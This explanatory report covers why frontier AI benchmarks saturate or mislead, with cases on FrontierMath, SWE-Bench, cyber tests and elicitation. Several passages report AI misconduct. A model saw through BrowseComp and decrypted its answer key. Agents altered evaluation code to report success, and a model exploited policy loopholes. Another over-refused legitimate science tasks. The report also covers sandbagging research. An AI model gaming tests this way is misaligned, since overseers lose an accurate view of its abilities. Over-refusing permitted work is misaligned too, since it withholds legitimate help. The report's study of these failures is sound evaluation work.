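# Evaluating and deploying AI models whose capabilities exceed standard benchmarks

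## What does a benchmark measure, and when does it stop telling models apart?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to estimate what an AI model can do. The tasks may be exam questions with one right answer, or bugs in a program that the model has to fix. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and regulators consult them. These uses assume that a higher score reflects greater ability. For the newest models, that assumption often fails near the top of the scale, where the best models get almost every task right and many of the remaining misses come from mistakes in the test.

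### What goes into a score

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how many choices go into a benchmark score. For each problem, the model writes a short Python function that returns the answer, and it earns one point or none. The rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* let the model run code for up to 30 seconds at a time and limit its reading and writing to a million tokens (word fragments). After 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer. The same model could well score differently under other limits.

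Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that take many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to reach a goal. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which an agent acts is called the scaffold (some developers say "harness"). Changing the scaffold can affect scores as much as moving to a new generation of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the model has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

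Developers publish results like these in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some results also help developers decide how to release the model. OpenAI's policy for this decision, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched, reports that Astra met the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It cites benchmark scores and tests by experts, who found that Astra without its safeguards could take over hardened web browsers through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, strengthened its monitoring, and set the launch version to refuse requests for working exploits.

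### Showing an ability and ruling one out

It is much harder for a developer to use a test to argue that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

One clean success can be enough to show that a model has an ability. While OpenAI was testing Astra on recent software flaws, the model discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. High scores need to be checked for successes that came from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in its training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer tasks may also be harder. Astra's score on the new tasks still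 shows that it can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks.

In a rule-out evaluation, the evaluator wants to use a poor result to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This works only if the model failed because it lacks that ability, but failures can have unrelated causes. The notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* record that Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, but that connection errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to mark those wrong. That November, Epoch AI raised every model's token budget tenfold because models kept running out. Tests can also miss abilities because they ask for the wrong thing, or because evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw the abilities out.

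A rule-out argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, also depends on the model failing parts of the test. Once the model passes nearly everything, the developer loses that evidence of safety, but the high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### Saturation and stagnation

People often call a used-up benchmark "saturated", but they use the word loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions. The top models' scores must be too close to separate statistically, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. The models' scores cluster below the ceiling, and a better kind of model may spread them out again. In the slides that accompany the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example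 of stagnation. The definition of saturation does not include human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

To measure saturation, the researchers take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. They then estimate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far the gap would wander by chance if someone drew a new set of similar tasks:

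SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

The textbook formula divides by n, the number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. Dividing the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 for a tie and approaches 0 as the gap widens. They call values from 0.7 "high" and from 0.9 "very high". A "high" value means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

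The researchers applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from 61 model reports that the large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and the researchers added others to cover kinds of test that were scarce in those reports. Twenty-three annotators recorded 14 properties that might be related to saturation, such as age, language, answer format and whether the test data were public. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high.

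The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues restored n in place of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also uses the best observed score as a proxy for the ceiling. This makes the second condition true by construction, and a benchmark can get a high index value even when every model does badly on it. The researchers acknowledge this.

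Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, though this trend is not statistically significant on its own. In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of tasks were most consistently associated with the index. The association with the number of tasks follows partly from the formula, because more tasks reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

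Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were better at telling models apart than others of similar age. But the two groups differ a good deal in age overall, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the experts. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not stay useful longer than multiple-choice ones. Those in several languages were on average 16 months younger than the rest, which probably explains why they seemed to last longer.

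Many designers keep their test data private so that models cannot train on the answers, but the study found that this gave no protection against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that if developers optimise for one kind of task for years, their models will come to do well on it even if the developers never see the test items. That is plausible, but the study compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones, so only a very large benefit from secrecy would have shown up. Designers therefore have reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but the evidence is too weak to justify abandoning it.

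Developers stop reporting results on tests that no longer make their models look good or provide useful information. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 include no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several leading models had passed 90%. Developers may also omit a score for other reasons, such as cost or marketing.

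### Faulty tasks and the noise ceiling

The highest meaningful score on a benchmark, called its noise ceiling, is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty or have wrong answer keys. Two programming benchmarks show how evaluators find this ceiling, usually late.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and runs tests on the code it writes. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the data, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, without prior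 knowledge of what the tests required, could therefore expect to score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the solutions in training, and it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI recommended it for less than five months. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit (The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to 8 July 2026). An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated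 each of these in its original code base, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review of every flagged task, five software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

The faults fell into four groups:

- Some tests are too strict. They demand details of the solution that the instructions never mention.
- Some instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
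- Some tests are too lax, so that an incomplete fix passes.
- Some instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% broken tasks and withdrew its recommendation. That puts the noise ceiling near 70%.

Yet the best model had scored 80.3%, above this ceiling. A model can exceed it because lax tests accept bad solutions, and because it can sometimes guess or remember what a strict test requires. Even if the best model solved every sound task, 8 to 14 points of its score, depending on which of the two counts is used, must come from tasks that the auditors judged broken. Two models that score a few points apart above the ceiling may differ only in how well they guess.

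An outside check is useful because OpenAI builds models that compete on this benchmark. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported auditing the full set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two results are compatible because the commenter's figure excludes tasks made too easy by lax tests. OpenAI's count may even be too low, because its reviewers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged.

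### How much a small test can miss

Faulty tasks also cause a second problem. Suppose a test has 200 items, and 6 of them have wrong answer keys, so every model fails them. The noise ceiling is then 194 out of 200, or 97%. Model A fails 4% of the 194 valid items and model B fails 0.5%. This difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, because A makes eight times as many mistakes.

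A gets about 186 items right and scores 93.1%. B gets about 193 right and scores 96.5%. The gap is 3.4 points. By the textbook formula its standard error is

√[ (0.931 × 0.069 + 0.965 × 0.035) / 200 ] ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. By the usual convention a gap counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 4.3 points. This one does not, and a careful reader of the two scores would have to call the models tied. If these were the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, the saturation index would be about 0.85, in the "high" category.

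With the same share of faulty items, a longer test would need about 330 items for the expected gap to reach the threshold, and even then the observed gap would fall short about half the time. Comparing the models item by item works better. A fails about 8 valid items and B about 1. If these do not overlap, a split of eight to one would arise by chance only about 4% of the time between equally good models, which is just rare enough to count as statistically significant. This comparison requires the item-level results, which are missing when a developer reports only the two totals.

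### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from new to saturated in fourteen months, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) recounts in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI added the tier in July 2025, when models had begun to make headway on the first three. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each condensing a research project of some weeks into one question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

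The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Two of those are public and are not scored, so 97.6% means 40 correct out of 41. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the new one. Some of that increase comes from fixing the test. If the errors had made all 19 faulty problems impossible to answer correctly, no model could have scored above 62% on the old version.

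The errors also cast doubt on an earlier plateau. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that the models had reached their limit. With so many faulty problems in the set, wrong answer keys probably caused part of the plateau, but nobody could have distinguished their effect from the models' own limits using the scores alone.

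OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems that counted in the old Tier 4. A leak should raise scores on those 28, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the rest, a difference it did not consider statistically significant. QbitAI reports that Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said publicly that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

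Tier 4 is not saturated in the strict sense. OpenAI listed five models on the new version, with scores of 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. The formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives a saturation index of about 0.18 for these scores, which they would call "low". The test still separates first place from fifth, but it can show an improvement of only one problem over Astra.

Epoch AI has already moved on to problems that mathematicians have not solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. The scores are bunched near the bottom of the scale, with almost all of it still unused, yet the index is 0.78, or "high".

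## Which abilities do existing tests miss, and why?

A model can have an ability that its test score doesn't show. The test may be too easy to separate the model from weaker ones, the grader may reject a correct answer, the evaluator may stop the run too early, or a trivial obstacle such as a pop-up window may keep the model from finishing the task. Some abilities go unrecorded because nobody wrote a test for them. Scores can also be too high, for instance when a model has trained on very similar tasks or succeeds only some of the time.

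### Tests that are too easy

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's hacking skills. The apparent size of its advance over earlier Claude models depended heavily on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the models on three tests.

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every one every time. This shows that the model can handle the hardest of those puzzles, but not how much further its ability goes.

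CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a description of it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on the 1,507 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship, scored 0.67. On these scores alone, the new model looks like a solid improvement.

The gap was far larger on a test that Anthropic built from flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. The new test used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, with five attempts per group. An attempt earned 1 point for full control of the program, half a point for partial control and nothing otherwise. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, so success on it is not the same as breaking into a complete browser.

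Nearly all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were less independent than they look. Anthropic therefore removed those two flaws and reran the test. Mythos Preview still led. Across both versions, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better than it had before the two flaws were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had identified those flaws as promising and wasted its attempts on them.

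Headroom only partly explains why the gap differs so much. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, and the Firefox test whether it can exploit one. Models may have improved more at exploiting flaws than at reproducing them.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the apparent tie. Some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, so the stronger version released in April had little room to score higher. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is one of these. Following a note in a later system card, it also lists Opus 4.6's CyberGym score as 74%, which would shrink Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16 points to 9.

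The difference appeared on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, newer benchmarks where scores could still rise. On an index Epoch AI built from about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

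These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it turned to indirect evidence. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that Mythos Preview was probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

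### Right answers marked wrong

τ²-bench, from the software company Sierra, tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to move a flight booked on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids changing such flights, and the scoring accepts only a refusal. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin, and let passengers in the higher cabins change flights. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flight, at extra cost to the customer. The benchmark's scoring counted this as a failure.

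Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic is more guarded in the model's system card, which calls the route a loophole that leads to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and reports a second one, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one. The written policy permits each step of the upgrade, so the answer was valid under the rules the model had, though an airline that wanted no changes at all might still object. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. The failing mark is therefore wrong as a measure of problem-solving, but easier to defend as a measure of whether the model respects a policy's purpose.

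Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline test, which fixed the loopholes and other errors in the tasks and grading. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original and 87.8% on the corrected version, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% and 77.4%. The original test did not show this difference of about ten points between the models, though the loopholes account for only part of it.

Anthropic has an interest in corrections that favour its newest model, but outsiders found similar faults in the airline section of the older τ-bench. Researchers at Princeton University kept only 26 of its 50 tasks in a cleaned version, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. They dropped tasks for faults such as wrong answer keys or keys that contradicted the policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined how often leading agents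 solved an airline task five times out of five. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated this rate by nearly 50%.

Grading can also be too strict. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". It scored 95% after the grading was fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues attribute 17 points of the increase to the grading, which leaves about 36 for the scaffold. The Princeton leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the benchmark as solved.

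Answer keys written by experts are sometimes wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, and the answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

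Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer matched in every case. Because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, the matches are unlikely to be luck and are strong evidence that Astra was right. A mistake that Astra and an expert shared would be harder to notice. This could happen if both relied on the same flawed formula, since many of the problems adapt a published calculation.

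As a model improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the answer key come from errors in the key. Suppose that 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to those errors. When a model that solves half the problems disagrees with the key, the model is right only about 5% of the time, but a model that solves 98% is right about 71% of the time. Evaluators of strong models therefore have to check disagreements instead of counting them all as failures. Anthropic has a similar rule of thumb that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model.

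### Runs that end too early

External testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. It broke through a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on one that imitated industrial control systems. According to Anthropic, performance was still improving when the runs reached their token limit. The testers therefore treated the results as a lower bound, since the model might have broken through the second network with a higher limit.

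There may be no obvious point to stop raising the token budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance rises with the logarithm of the tokens they use, so each tenfold increase in the budget improves performance by about the same amount. Limits on the length of a single answer can also matter. On one TheoPhysEval problem, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit and gave no valid answer when it had web access, but it solved the problem without web access.

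Too few attempts can also hide an ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network called Cooling Tower. The April version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. If 30% is the true success rate, an evaluator who made three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

Evaluators often keep budgets small because large runs are expensive to repeat. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, spent about $1,000 to have an agent build and publish one simple iPhone app. They put the cost at about $20,000 for an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. At one attempt per task, a benchmark of 200 such tasks would cost between $200,000 and $4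 million per model.

### Obstacles unrelated to the task

An agent that could do the main work may get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), a limit on how many requests it can send, or an awkward button. In some evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%.

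The machine that runs a test can also distort the results. While testing Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found that tight resource limits made results unreliable by up to 13%, mostly because the test environments ran out of memory. Doubling the limits when a failure occurred brought such errors below 1%.

Safeguards are a more complicated obstacle. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an evaluation of that model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks because it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch was noted only in a separate log entry, so anyone who looked only at the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators reported one set of results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and another that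 included the mixed ones.

A test score that combines a model's ability with its refusals may be more useful to a customer than a measure of ability alone, because it measures how the product behaves as sold. But someone who wants to know what the model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards should not count a refusal as a lack of ability.

### Abilities nobody tested for

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. In 2 of its 1,266 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 instead worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answer key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. In one case, the model began to suspect that the question came from a benchmark after hundreds of failed searches. Anthropic said it had never seen this before. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and BrowseComp was not designed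 to measure it. A grader that checks only the final answer would record such a run as a successful search, overstating the model's search ability and missing its ability to identify the test and decrypt the answers.

More often, evaluators test the right subject in the wrong form. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single step, while the model had improved mainly on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, and these showed the progress much more clearly.

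### Scores that are too high

To grade answers automatically, benchmark designers have to specify exactly what counts as success. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this specification also makes the task easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A benchmark also consists of tasks and a scoring program, and some software platforms are now used for both testing and training. A model can therefore become very good at a type of test without improving as much at the work the test is meant to represent.

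Agents also take shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found the answers online, copied a later fix from a project's version history, or changed the evaluation code to report success. Even without shortcuts, passing a test may overstate an agent's ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench would reject half of the solutions that pass its tests.

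A high average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, layout or details but keep the same logic. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

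The researchers' main measure is stricter than the usual share of correct answers. It is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers out of six on the four questions, the family's score is

[C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A question with six correct answers contributes a factor of 15/15, or 1. One mistake reduces that to 5/15, so a single slip in 24 answers cuts the whole family's score to a third.

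These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. The last column is more informative for a company that wants to run a simple task thousands of times without checking the results.

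Part of this shortfall comes from questions that a model fails on nearly every run. Astra's score rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four tries at each question instead of one, which suggests that it fails about eleven questions nearly every time. If these are spread over different families, they account for almost all of its shortfall. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half to questions that it sometimes gets right.

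About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only 3.1 on visual ones.

The failure rates do not apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting the questions, so this selection did not target them directly. The strict measure can understate what a model can do, since it counts refusals and cut-off answers as failures. Without the refusals, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

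The comparison with people is weaker than the benchmark's premise suggests. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept its family only if at least three answered correctly. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. They were not given the variants or asked the same question repeatedly, so the study does not show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

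## How can evaluators draw out abilities that a model does not show at first?

If a model does badly on a test, evaluators can change the prompt, add tools, allow more computing or train the model further, and see whether the score rises. They call this elicitation. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test run shows and what the same model can do with better elicitation, can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

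*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well with the prompt it is given. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. A bad result therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt may exist.

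### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Rewriting the prompt takes the least effort. Evaluators can clarify ambiguous instructions, use a format that suits the model, ask the model to reason step by step, or put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting). This needs no special access and helps when a model has simply misunderstood the task, but the results are erratic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), some of them Bible verses, on several models. Different models responded to different prompts, and some apparently unrelated prompts raised scores.

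Tools and scaffolds take more engineering. In March 2024, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published elicitation guidelines that call for at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can read, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model's context (the text it can take in at once). AISI also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The gains can be large, as they were for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. But the score then reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold might raise it again.

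*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends always scoring models the same way when comparing them. Evaluators may vary prompts and settings between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a poor result with an ill-suited prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do.

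### Larger token budgets

With a larger token budget, a model can explore for longer, notice its mistakes and start again. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported results from giving models much larger budgets than usual on hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget went from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

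A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, a suite of 70 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,500 per model.

To see how far this holds outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the scaffold summarised their earlier work when their context filled up. The gain over a typical published budget varied widely between benchmarks:

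| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | programming | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
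| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Evaluators already run Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro with millions of tokens, so the small gains there don't mean that tokens are of little use in programming. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

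AISI also measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that AISI predicts the model will complete at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate on hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A tight budget prevents models from finishing the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

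A small token budget can also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Giving a model more tokens doesn't always raise its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model barely improved on Cybench with a much larger budget, apparently because it spent the tokens without getting closer to a solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work, where agents often kept running searches after missing the key piece of data. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Evaluators can raise the budget until the score stops rising,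 but the score may level off because the scaffold uses tokens poorly.

### Repeated sampling

Evaluators can also let a model try the same task many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% success rate, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. It takes 114 tries to raise that chance to 90%. At $10 a try, each success would cost $500 on average.

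Irregular decides how long each attempt should run by using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the limit on run length increases, this cost falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. An attacker with a valuable target might pay far more than the minimum cost per success, so the cheapest setting does not necessarily show the full risk.

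The formula applies to a single task. A model that averages 2% on a benchmark may solve 2 tasks out of 100 every time and never solve the others, in which case giving it 50 tries at each task would not raise its score.

Repeated tries count only if someone can recognise a correct answer. On a question with four options, random guessing produces at least one correct answer in ten tries 94% of the time, but that doesn't help a person who can't tell which answer is correct. A hacker can test an attack by running it, whereas a patient with 50 different pieces of medical advice has no such way to check them.

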